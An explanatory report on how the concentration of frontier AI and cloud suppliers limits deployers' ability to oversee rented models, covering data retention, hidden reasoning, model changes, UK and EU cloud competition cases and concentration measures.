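# How the small number of frontier AI suppliers affects their customers' ability to oversee AI

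## Who controls what when a company rents an AI model

Most organisations that use advanced AI pay for access to a model they do not own. For example, a program at a bank or hospital sends text to a model running on somebody else's machines and receives an answer. These requests go through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software use another's. The firm that developed the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is the provider. The organisation that uses the model and is responsible for the results is the deployer.

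Two other kinds of company often stand between the model's developer and the customer. A cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, resells access to several providers' models. A downstream provider builds someone else's model into a product and sells it under its own name. Hiring software often involves both. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) counts more than 250 commercial AI tools for personnel departments and reports that employers depend on the vendors but lack ways to assess how the underlying models were trained. An employer that rejects an applicant on such a tool's advice is the deployer, though both a software vendor and a cloud platform may stand between it and the company that built the model.

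The AI supply chain has many customers and few major suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to map business ties among 4,520 organisations. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties. The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80% of ties, and concentration has drifted upwards since the end of 2023 even though many more firms have joined. In a ranking based on who supplies models to whom, Amazon and Anthropic are near the top and US federal agencies are near the bottom. The paper counts only documented ties, so it misses private contracts. It also may count a huge sale the same as a small one, so its figures don't measure market share.

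### One request, there and back

An imaginary insurer's software sends claimants' letters to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and asks for a summary and a recommendation. The software reaches the model through Bedrock, which belongs to Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

The insurer's staff pick the model by name, choose which letters to send it and write the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every letter. If the insurer bought its claims software from a vendor, the vendor probably wrote some of those instructions too. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the supply chain can add its own prompts, which can significantly change the model's behaviour, and that deployers and users will often not know about them.

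AWS checks each Bedrock request against the account's data retention mode. The insurer sets this mode itself, on a scale from no storage to storage with human review, according to AWS's *Data retention* page. Each model also has a minimum mode, and a request from an account below the minimum fails. For Fable 5.2 the minimum is human review. AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them, because the provider requires this "as a condition of access". An insurer that has promised claimants that nobody will store their letters must therefore break the promise, obtain an exemption or use another model. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the data went to Anthropic itself, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that an automatic classifier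 flags, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

The model that answers may not be the one the insurer requested. When AWS announced Fable 5 on Bedrock, it told customers that prompts judged harmful would go to Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, and be billed at that model's price. The deployer does not decide which prompts count as harmful.

Before it answers, Fable 5.2 works through the problem in a long stretch of text called its chain of thought. The insurer cannot switch this off and never sees the text. Under Anthropic's *Thinking* guide, customers can request a summary written by a different model; by default, they get an empty field. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the insurer's software must return unchanged if the exchange continues with tools. Anthropic bills for every token (word fragment) of this reasoning, even though the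 insurer cannot read it. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in its answer may lead to a refusal. Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse. If a claim is disputed, the insurer can produce the letter, the recommendation and at best a paraphrase of how the model got from one to the other.

The model's answer returns through Bedrock, where the insurer can get a decent record of the exchange. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a log that sits in the customer's own account and holds the time, the caller's identity, the model's ID, and the text sent and received. The log is off by default and covers only one of Bedrock's two main endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests). Retention settings for individual projects exist only on the other endpoint. So a deployer that wants strict retention rules for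 its medical claims and looser ones for marketing copy can't use the platform's log and has to build its own.

### What oversight needs

Oversight here means a deployer's ability to know what a system is, check how it behaves, and stop or change its use. In practice, this depends on seven things, and the provider controls the decisive part of most of them.

| Needed for oversight | What the deployer holds | What others hold |
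|---|---|---|
| Identity and version of the model | The name it requests | Provider: what actually runs under that name |
| Logs | Its own records, and the platform's log where available | Platform: which calls it can log. Provider: how long it insists others keep data |
| Visible reasoning | A choice between a summary and nothing (Claude) | Provider: the full reasoning |
| Notice of changes | Its own tests, run after the fact | Provider and platform: whether to warn, and how early |
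| Incident reports | Complaints from its own users | Provider: knowledge of failures across all its customers |
| Power to stop | Can stop sending requests at any time | Provider and platform: can also cut the service off |
| A workable alternative | The money and staff to prepare one | The market: whether a comparable model exists |

The firmest published terms are those on notice, at least for model retirement. For models that reached Bedrock on or after 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* page sets the notice before removal at six months for most models and 45 days for the rest. For earlier models, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* page sets a minimum of six months. After the final date, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider, and AWS does not move customers to a newer model automatically. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's own schedule, with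 exceptions for safety or compliance. Once AWS has scheduled a model for retirement, customers may lose access after 15 days without using it, even if they are keeping it as a backup.

A model can change while keeping its name. Cen, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI* that base models frequently receive unexpected or undocumented updates, and that developers have to adapt their products to keep them working.

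Incident reports are harder because the information they need is scattered across customers. Suppose the model starts to misread dosages in doctors' letters. Forty customers each notice two or three odd results, but none can tell whether the cause is the model, their own software or chance. Only the provider could combine what they have seen. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps the next company along, but little beyond that. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) similarly notes that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages.

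The provider's knowledge is also limited, since it does not know what an insurer does with a recommendation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that some risks come from the way several suppliers' components interact and appear only when the customer uses the system. No supplier could have reported those risks in advance. For that reason Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants information to flow both ways. Deployers need suppliers to tell them about development practices so that they can meet their legal responsibilities (EU law now has rules on this), and they need a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them.

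A deployer can stop using a rented model at any time, but how useful that is depends on how well the company can do the work another way. An insurer that uses a model to read claims letters can stop sending it letters immediately, but if claims then pile up with nobody to read them, management will switch the system back on within days.

### Leaving and complaining

A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can leave, or stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses "exit" and "voice" in 1970. A supplier listens to complaints partly because it fears losing the customer.

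A company can have a choice of sellers and still depend on one supplier. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists Claude Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's own API, two AWS services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. A company that moves from one of these to another may get different logs or storage rules, but Anthropic still trains the model, withholds its reasoning and decides when to replace it. To escape those decisions, the company has to switch to another supplier's model, which means rewriting prompts that worked and testing the whole system again. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how applications built around one model's idiosyncrasies become costly to "transplant", which keeps customers with their provider and so reinforces concentration.

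Switching models is getting easier in some ways. AWS (2026) offers a migration tool that replaces an application's model without changing the rest of its code, at no charge beyond the normal price of the service it belongs to. The tool does not improve a weaker rival model, and a deployer in a regulated industry will still want its own evidence that the new model handles its cases properly.

Customers' complaints carry less weight when the provider is much larger than they are. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a provider may depend only a little on each customer, while the customer may depend on the provider for something essential to its business. The provider can therefore offer standard contracts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at will. Some customers do get special terms, as the exemptions and private arrangements on Bedrock show,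 but these do not help customers who cannot get them. Customers also cannot complain about changes they have not noticed.

### A worked example

Suppose the current service is worth 100 a year to the insurer, after paying for it. The best alternative is worth 85, and moving costs 10. The provider now worsens its oversight terms: it stores data for longer, say, or stops supplying summaries of the reasoning. Call the loss to the insurer *d*. Staying is worth 100 − *d*. Leaving is worth 85 − 10 = 75. The insurer does better by staying as long as *d* is below 25. In general,

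largest loss the customer will bear = (value of current service − value of best alternative) + cost of moving.

If a stronger rival worth 98 appears, leaving is worth 88 and the margin falls by 13, to 12. The cost of moving has not changed, so the whole drop comes from the better rival. A shortage of comparable suppliers therefore explains that part of the provider's freedom. Of the remaining 12, 10 is the cost of moving, which would remain even in a market full of excellent rivals.

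In the same example, the insurer's complaints have less effect when its alternatives are poor. Suppose the provider imposes a loss of 15 and the insurer threatens to leave. With the weaker rival, staying is worth 85 and leaving 75, so a provider that knows the market can ignore the threat. With the stronger rival, leaving is worth 88, so the insurer would be better off leaving.

The example counts the full cost of moving in a single year. An insurer that expects to stay with its new supplier for five years can spread the 10 over those years at 2 a year, which cuts the two margins to 17 and 4. A provider can also use its margin to raise prices. If it charges 20 more, the insurer facing the weaker rival will accept only 5 more in worse terms. The margin limits only losses that the deployer can see. If the model changes under the same name and the insurer does not find out, *d* is zero in its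 calculation, however large the harm.

More rivals would not necessarily mean better oversight, because providers compete on what buyers ask for. If buyers compare models on accuracy, speed and price and never ask about version histories or incident reports, a close rival may be just as opaque as the incumbent. The people with the most to lose from a badly supervised model are often claimants or job applicants rather than buyers, and the deployer considers their losses only as far as the law or its own conscience requires.

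Some of the terms that deployers see as a loss of control exist to catch misuse. A company that sees traffic from thousands of customers can spot patterns that no single customer could see. Catching misuse is the stated purpose of the 30-day storage on Bedrock, where AWS runs automated checks on the retained traffic and may question customers and suspend those who do not reply. If every deployer could refuse this storage, a fraud ring that spread its work over many accounts might be harder to stop. How much harder is difficult to judge from outside, because the public documents describe the checks but give no figures for what they catch. The checks also look for customers who break the rules, so they would not warn an insurer whose model had begun to misread dosages.

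## The UK cloud inquiry and how concentration is measured

A customer's power over its supplier depends on how good the next-best supplier is and how difficult or expensive it is to switch. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied both in cloud computing, where businesses, including AI companies, rent the machines and software that run their services. The inquiry opened on 5 October 2023, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* page. On 31 July 2025, the inquiry group decided that competition was not working well, for reasons given in the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025).

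### Shares, profits and switching

The group divided cloud services into two markets, one in which customers rent processing, storage and networking, and another in which they rent tools for building and running applications. It measured both markets across the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and published each company's 2024 share as a range.

| Company | Raw computing | Tools for applications |
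|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon (AWS) | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Oracle, IBM and the other suppliers are smaller than Google. Market shares can mislead if customers are already leaving, so the group also looked at capacity, the flow of revenue and who was winning new customers. It concluded that Microsoft and AWS would probably keep their lead. It then compared their profits with their cost of capital, the return that investors require. Both companies had earned substantially more than that for years, which is hard to do where rivals can enter easily.

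The evidence on prices was less clear. Some had risen and others had fallen, and customers spoke well of the cloud companies' quality and innovation. The case for harm therefore rests mostly on market structure, profits and the difficulty of switching providers. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and the group calculated, as an illustration, that they would be overpaying by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% higher than in a well-functioning market. It did not find that prices were 5% too high.

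Fewer than 1% of customers switch cloud provider each year. This rate alone doesn't show why the others stay, since some may be satisfied. But the group also found that many customers believe the costs of switching, or of using several clouds at once, outweigh the benefits. Large customers are more likely than small ones to use more than one cloud, but even they generally spend most of their money with one main provider.

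### Why customers stay

Cloud companies charge customers for moving data out. The inquiry group found that these charges, known as egress fees, discourage customers from switching providers and from using more than one. Small customers and those with a lot of stored data are most affected. The fees also give rivals less reason to compete for a customer who would face a large bill for leaving.

Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue in an opinion piece, *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, that data transfer fees hardly matter. They cite a report for the European Commission that put one-time transfer costs below 1% of a customer's yearly cloud spending. Reconfiguring the data, running two systems during the move and paying twice for software licences cost far more. They also write that small businesses have always been able to move data freely, which contradicts the CMA. But the 1%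 figure covers a single move, and a company that stores its records on one cloud and analyses them on another pays whenever data moves between them.

For a deployer that only sends text to a model, egress fees barely matter. A million claims letters of 5 kilobytes each come to 5 gigabytes, about as much as one high-definition film. Recorded phone calls and medical scans are much larger.

Technical barriers are harder to remove than fees. Each cloud company builds its services with its own features and interfaces, so customers struggle to compare them, connect them or replace one with another. Staff who know one cloud may not know how to use another. Data takes time to travel between clouds, and the providers explain too little about how to get around these problems.

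Microsoft's software licences are another obstacle. Many companies cannot or will not give up products such as Windows Server, the SQL Server database and Microsoft's office programs. The group found that Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for this software than it charges customers on Azure, its own cloud. Customers with existing licences usually cannot use them on AWS or Google. Customers use some of these products far more on Azure than on other clouds, and the group thought the licensing terms were at least partly responsible. Hogg and Bulla, who dismiss concerns about egress fees, agree with the CMA about licensing.

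The group found that discounts for customers who commit to a certain level of spending do not harm competition in their current form, and that free credits for new customers do not harm it at present.

AI played only a small part in the decision, and the CMA examined the companies that develop the models in separate work. The group found that AI services had little influence on which cloud a customer chose, and that selling access to models was still a small part of the big three's business, though it expected both to grow. So a typical deployer in 2025 had probably chosen its cloud for reasons other than AI, and could then use the AI models that cloud offered.

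### The CMA's choice of voluntary changes

Since 2025 the CMA has had the power to give a company "strategic market status" in a digital market and then impose rules on its conduct. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's Board prioritise investigating Microsoft and AWS for this status in cloud services. It called this the only effective remedy that could address all the problems it had found.

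In March 2026 the Board instead accepted voluntary changes from the two companies and opened no cloud investigation, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both companies agreed to give UK customers at least 180 days to move out without egress fees, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. Customers qualify even if they move only one service. Those who use several clouds side by side pay no more than the cost of the transfer. The companies also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

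Hogg and Bulla object that companies move data too slowly to benefit from the fee waivers, and that the waivers require customers to leave a cloud entirely. The new UK terms largely address both objections but not licensing, where the Board saw no material progress.

Tech Policy Press describes the commitments as non-binding, which is true of the companies' promises to the CMA. But both companies also agreed to write the fee terms into UK customers' contracts, so a customer wrongly charged for leaving can rely on the contract. The other commitments depend on the companies' goodwill and the threat of an investigation. Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, told The Stack that the decision was "perfectly sensible and pragmatic". Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company, warned that voluntary commitments are difficult to enforce.

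*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October 2026 both companies had dropped the switching fees and begun linking their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted it to be easier to manage logins and access rights across clouds, and to move systems between clouds. It has not ruled out a full investigation and plans another update in spring 2027. In November it asked developers for evidence on managing access across clouds and moving systems between them, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026) page.

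Access rights matter for oversight. An insurer that wants to know which employee or program sent a letter to a model relies on its cloud's identity system. If it moves to another cloud, it has to set up those identities again before its logs can show who sent what. The March package does not address what a model's developer tells customers about the model.

The CMA took up the licensing problem in a separate investigation of Microsoft's business software, which it opened in May 2026. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that market, and it must decide by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) page. Stanciuc reports that one early question is whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Microsoft rejects the CMA's view and says its products, including Copilot, are open to others.

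### The EU's designation of AWS and Azure

The EU has gone further with its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. A company normally qualifies by meeting numerical thresholds, including 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that cloud companies had not qualified because they sell mainly through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count.

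The Commission can also designate a company after a market investigation, based on factors such as its size, its hold on customers and the cost of switching. It opened investigations of AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025 and designated both on 8 December 2026, making them the first cloud services designated under the act. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites the two companies' nearly two decades in the lead, the breadth of their services and proprietary features that make it hard to leave. Less than a month before, Kirkwood notes, a global Microsoft outage had hit government services, healthcare, schools and the police.

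Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply and face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they do not. They must let users take their data out continuously and in real time, and they may not restrict switching between the software services offered on their clouds. Kirkwood points out that few of the act's other duties suit cloud computing. A third investigation, into whether the act can deal with unfair practices in the cloud, is still open. Amazon has said it will go to court, and Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google, according to *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026).

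These duties apply to the cloud companies. They may help an insurer move its records from AWS to Google Cloud, but they do not require Anthropic to explain a change in Claude, and the insurer would see the same change on either cloud.

The Commission also gave AI much more weight than the CMA had. Its preliminary findings of June 2026 called the two companies' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Eleven months earlier, the CMA had found that AI played a limited role. Both may be right, since the CMA expected AI to matter more with time. If companies now choose a cloud for its AI, they also take on that cloud's fees, technical quirks and licensing terms, which make it harder to leave a disappointing model. Hogg and Bulla note that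 OpenAI now sells through clouds other than Azure, which weakens this tie between model and cloud.

### The concentration index

Competition authorities often sum up a market in one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, take each company's market share in per cent, square it and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three companies have market shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the index is 40² + 30² + 30² = 3,400. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero. Squaring the shares gives large companies extra weight. If the two companies with 30% merge, the shares become 40% and 60% and the index rises to 5,200, although the customers and products are the same.

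Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. A score of 3,400 gives about 2.9, so this market is roughly as concentrated as one with three equal-sized companies. Since 2023, US antitrust agencies have treated a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The threshold in their 2010 guidelines was 2,500.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the index for every layer of the AI supply chain. For cloud infrastructure worldwide it is 1,410, with the top three companies holding 63% of the market. This is consistent with the shares Kirkwood reports for AWS (28%), Azure (21%) and Google (14%), whose squares add up to 1,421. Akimitsu leaves out small companies that a source reports only as a group, so the true figure is somewhat higher.

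The CMA's ranges lead to a different result for the UK and its neighbours. In raw computing, the lowest index consistent with them is 30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825, if all the other companies are tiny. The highest is about 3,400, with shares of 40%, 40%, 10% and just under 10%. Even the lowest figure is above the American threshold of 1,800. In tools for applications, the same method gives an index between 525 and 1,800, which is at or below that threshold.

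The cloud market is highly concentrated or only moderately so, depending on where its boundaries are drawn. A company that sells mainly in Asia lowers the worldwide concentration index but adds little to a British insurer's choice of suppliers. Akimitsu reviews research that found the same problem in the United States, where national concentration rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. Akimitsu also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a company may gain market share simply because it is better than its rivals.

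### Measuring the model market

Figures for AI models vary even more. Akimitsu's are in the first three rows below, with the cloud figures for comparison.

| What the index covers | Index | Equivalent number of equals |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models on OpenRouter, by provider, 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | about 9 companies |
| Frontier models, by developer, 2025 | about 490 | about 20 companies |
| Frontier models, by developer's country, January to July 2026 | about 5,539 | about 2 countries |
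| Cloud infrastructure worldwide, 2025 | 1,410 | about 7 companies |
| Raw computing, UK and European Economic Area, 2024 (from the CMA's ranges) | 1,825–3,400 | 3 to 5 companies |

Akimitsu concludes that public debate about AI monopolies has focused on the wrong layer. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those bottlenecks can make AI scarce or hold back new entrants. A deployer's everyday problems with logs, versions and notice come from its model and cloud suppliers, so the lower scores in those layers deserve a closer look.

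The developer figure of 490 appears to come from counts of released models, 164 of them in 2025. These counts treat a model that hardly anyone uses the same as one with hundreds of millions of users. The figure shows that many organisations can build a frontier model, but not how many of them a hospital would seriously consider.

The OpenRouter figure measures use, but among an unusual group of users. OpenRouter is a routing platform that lets developers connect once and send requests to models from many providers. Its users have already done much of the technical work needed to switch models, and many presumably chose it to compare models or find low prices. A bank that buys Claude through Bedrock, or ChatGPT through a company-wide contract, does not appear in the data. Akimitsu warns that the figure is a snapshot of one platform and does not cover all model use.

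An invented example shows how far such a sample can mislead. Suppose companies buy 100 units of AI work: 50 directly from provider A, 40 directly from provider B, and 10 through a router, one from each of ten providers including A and B. The router's data covers only those last 10 units, so it gives an index of 1,000 and doesn't show the direct purchases. In the whole market, A has 51%, B has 41% and the other eight have 1% each, so the index is 2,601 + 1,681 + 8 = 4,290.

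OpenRouter's mix of models also looks different from what a cautious corporate buyer would purchase. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66% of activity, and American developers for 33%. A bank whose rules exclude Chinese developers would be left with the American third. Each American company's share of that smaller market is three times its share of the whole, so its contribution to the index is nine times as large. If American companies contributed 400 of the original 1,149 points, the index for the smaller market would be about 3,600.

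Better data would not settle the matter, because each measure counts something different. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic, and argues that comparable data covering the whole market are difficult to find. Suppose provider A processes 100 million tokens at $10 per million, and provider B processes 900 million at $1 per million. A has 10% of the tokens but 53% of the turnover ($1,000 of $1,900). A third company that gives its model away for customers to run on their own machines has no turnover from them and may be unable to count their tokens. It may still lead on downloads, even if half of those who downloaded the model never opened it. Web traffic includes visits to a chatbot's website but not API use, such as an insurer's software calling a model.

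When market shares cannot be measured, Thomas proposes studying competition and its effects directly, with surveys among the main tools, instead of treating market definition, shares and market power as separate steps. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) similarly proposes replacing a single index with a dashboard that covers market power, entry, innovation, changes in companies' positions, switching and access to important inputs. Switching is closest to a deployer's concerns, but none of the six covers what customers can find out about the product they are buying.

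### When only one supplier will do

An index describes a whole market, but each deployer can choose only from the part that meets its needs. Suppose the insurer with the claims letters starts with a dozen providers. It needs a model that reads handwriting in Polish and English, and five models do that well enough. Its records are on one cloud, which offers three of the five. Two of those three have storage terms that would break the insurer's promises to claimants. That leaves one provider, so the index for this task is 10,000, whatever the figure for the whole market.

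The case for calling this market concentrated is therefore stronger for particular tasks than for AI models in general. Even for the insurer's task, another provider may release a model next month that reads Polish handwriting. Some of the insurer's requirements may also be preferences, since it could move its letters to a second cloud, use two models in sequence, or send the hardest letters to a human. An open-weight model on its own machines might handle the simple letters.

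The provider may also not know that the insurer has no workable alternative. If it sells on the same terms to everyone, it has to keep those terms acceptable to customers who could leave, which also protects the insurer. That protection weakens when providers grant exemptions to individual customers. A large bank with three workable alternatives can negotiate shorter storage or a longer notice period for itself, and the provider can then leave the standard terms unchanged for the insurer.

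The insurer can find out which position it is in by testing models on its own past letters, but not from published market shares. It can set a minimum standard in advance, run a few hundred letters through every model it is allowed to use, and count how many models meet the standard. It needs to repeat the test from time to time, because providers release new models and withdraw old ones.

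## What competition authorities say about foundation models

An insurer can test which models read its letters well enough, but it cannot see the contracts between model developers and the cloud companies that fund them and resell their models. Public authorities can demand such contracts and question a whole industry. Since 2023, the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises governments on economic policy, have studied foundation models. These are large general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, that other companies adapt to their own tasks.

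### The CMA's principles

The CMA began its review in May 2023 and proposed a set of principles for the industry that September. It revised them the following April, in the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), and settled on six:

- **Access:** developers can get data, computing power, expertise and funding without undue restriction.
- **Diversity:** customers can find many kinds of model, sold or released in different ways.
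- **Choice:** customers can decide how to use models and can switch without getting locked in to one provider.
- **Fair dealing:** companies do not unfairly favour their own products or force customers to buy one product to get another.
- **Transparency:** businesses and consumers get the information about risks and limits that they need to choose well.
- **Accountability:** developers and deployers each take responsibility for what they control.

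The 2023 list also included flexibility, which the CMA later merged into choice. The CMA urged companies to follow the principles, which are not law, and reminded them that consumer law already applied.

Before the 2023 report, some companies told the CMA that they found it relatively easy to switch models, but the CMA was unsure that this would last. When it asked again, most of the companies it spoke to had never switched. One thought the cost was similar to that of changing any other software, and worthwhile. Others worried about exclusivity clauses and technical obstacles. Some considered legal protection. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had promised to cover business customers against copyright claims, which not every developer could afford to do. The CMA did not measure the cost of switching or how long it takes.

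Companies also told the CMA that deployers need to know how a developer trained its model, on what data, and which risks and biases it found. Some developers said they already supplied system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. The CMA agreed that deployers need this information, and said that without it they cannot know how much risk they are taking on.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) expected strong competition to give developers more reason to make their models accurate, reliable and safe, and thought they might also compete on accountability. Its interviews suggest this effect is limited, because clients and investors reportedly press developers harder to publish figures on performance and accuracy than to provide information on a model's weaknesses.

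By April 2024 the CMA was also worried about partnerships. It had found more than 90 since 2019 between six large companies (Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia) and firms that build or use foundation models or supply tools for them. In most, the large company seemed to hold a minority stake in the smaller one, and often several of the large companies had backed the same firm. The CMA accepted that a partnership can bring a new developer scarce chips and its first customers, but it feared that partnerships could protect the large companies from competition and that some companies had structured deals to avoid merger control. The CMA relied on public announcements, which seldom reveal what a partner can demand.

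### The FTC's study of three partnerships

The FTC got documents directly from the companies under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its technology staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The sums below come from press reports and company announcements that the staff collected.

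| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | What the developer agreed to spend on its partner's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money that cloud companies invest in AI developers returns to them as payment for servers. One cloud company said it could resell the servers or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

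The cloud companies received a financial interest in the developers and a share of some of their revenue. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no voting rights, according to press reports. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. At least one deal let a cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.

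At least one deal also included a clause that barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own API before releasing it on its partner's cloud, or from reserving a substantially better model for its direct customers. This protects deployers that buy through the cloud from getting older or substantially weaker models, but they have no say in the clause, and the two companies can drop it.

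Cloud companies got technical details of their AI partners' leading models and the methods for training them. At least one saw its partner's customer numbers and changes in its partner's weekly revenue, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Some partners placed engineers in each other's teams, which one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

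A deployer overseeing a model would want some of these rights: early notice of decisions, technical detail, performance data, and engineers to call when something fails. Developers can evidently provide them to a partner that invests billions. They could not lend engineers to thousands of insurers, and an insurer has no use for a developer's revenue figures. But developers could warn ten thousand customers of a change with little more effort than warning one.

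The staff did not do a formal legal or economic analysis, and to protect trade secrets they often did not say which company had which right. The documents run only to September 2024, and OpenAI has since begun to sell through clouds other than Microsoft's. The staff warned that the deals could raise a developer's cost of switching clouds, which is different from a deployer's cost of switching models.

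FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented in part. In August 2025, after a change of administration, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* that the study's significance "remains uncertain".

### The OECD's evidence on prices and entry

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief of June 2026, has the strongest evidence of lively competition. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80%. The index adjusts for quality, so it also falls when a better model is released at the old price. Over the same period, the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and the number of models on offer from 22 to 453.

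The OECD also tracks which models give the best performance for their price. Suppose model A scores 90 on standard tests and costs $10 per million tokens, B scores 80 and costs $2, and C scores 75 and costs $3. A and B are on what the OECD calls the economic frontier, but C is not, because B scores higher and costs less. Over three years the number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight, and they typically stay there for only a few months. The OECD, which also cites research by Demirer and colleagues (2025), takes this turnover as a sign of competitive pressure on both established and new companies.

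Few of the eight developers may offer a model that suits a particular deployer's task, since a developer can reach the frontier with a cheap model of middling quality. Prices per token can also be misleading. If the price falls by 80% but an AI agent uses ten times as many tokens as a chatbot did, the bill doubles.

The OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning a few companies dominate it, and expects the risks to grow, partly because companies that own several layers of the supply chain can favour their own products. Küsters and Kullas (2026) are also worried. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, they call computing power the most significant bottleneck, but report a dramatic rise in the use of open-source models. The disagreement is mostly about whether the turnover among developers will last.

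Company data give some support to the concern that AI will weaken competition. According to the OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), sales tend to be more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated. Companies' markups (the gap between their prices and their costs) grow faster where there is more AI patenting, and large companies often buy AI start-ups. These are correlations, and successful companies may have more money to spend on AI.

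The June brief also discusses developers that offer their best models only to some customers, such as Anthropic, which released its Mythos models to a select group of companies for cybersecurity reasons. The OECD argues that this can give those companies an undue advantage over their rivals. Selective release also affects oversight, because a company outside the group cannot test the model, even if its software vendor uses it.

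The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (2025) examines how AI can change competition in markets such as insurance, where companies use AI but do not sell it. AI may help small companies enter these markets by letting them do more with fewer staff, but limited access to data and restrictive models could hold them back. The OECD found that the effect depends heavily on the industry and the company. It left for future research the question of who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

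### Why a developer may limit what it shares

None of these authorities measured how much harder it becomes for a company to switch models the longer it uses one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this mathematically over two periods. In the first, a deployer builds a product on the only model available. In the second, a rival developer offers another model, and the deployer can stay or switch.

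The first developer chooses a fee and a level of openness, which covers everything it shares to help customers adapt its model, from documentation and tools to the trained parameters themselves. Write *f* for the fee per unit of use, *s* for openness (how much the developer shares), and *r* for what the deployer earns per unit of use. The better the product, the more people use it, so *q* stands for both quality and use. Adapting the model to reach quality *q* costs

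*c* × *q*² ÷ (1 + *s*),

where *c* sets the general level of cost. The deployer's profit is (*r* − *f*) × *q* minus this cost, and it is highest in the first period when

*q*₁ = (1 + *s*) × (*r* − *f*) ÷ 2*c*.

A lower fee or more openness therefore leads the deployer to invest more in its product.

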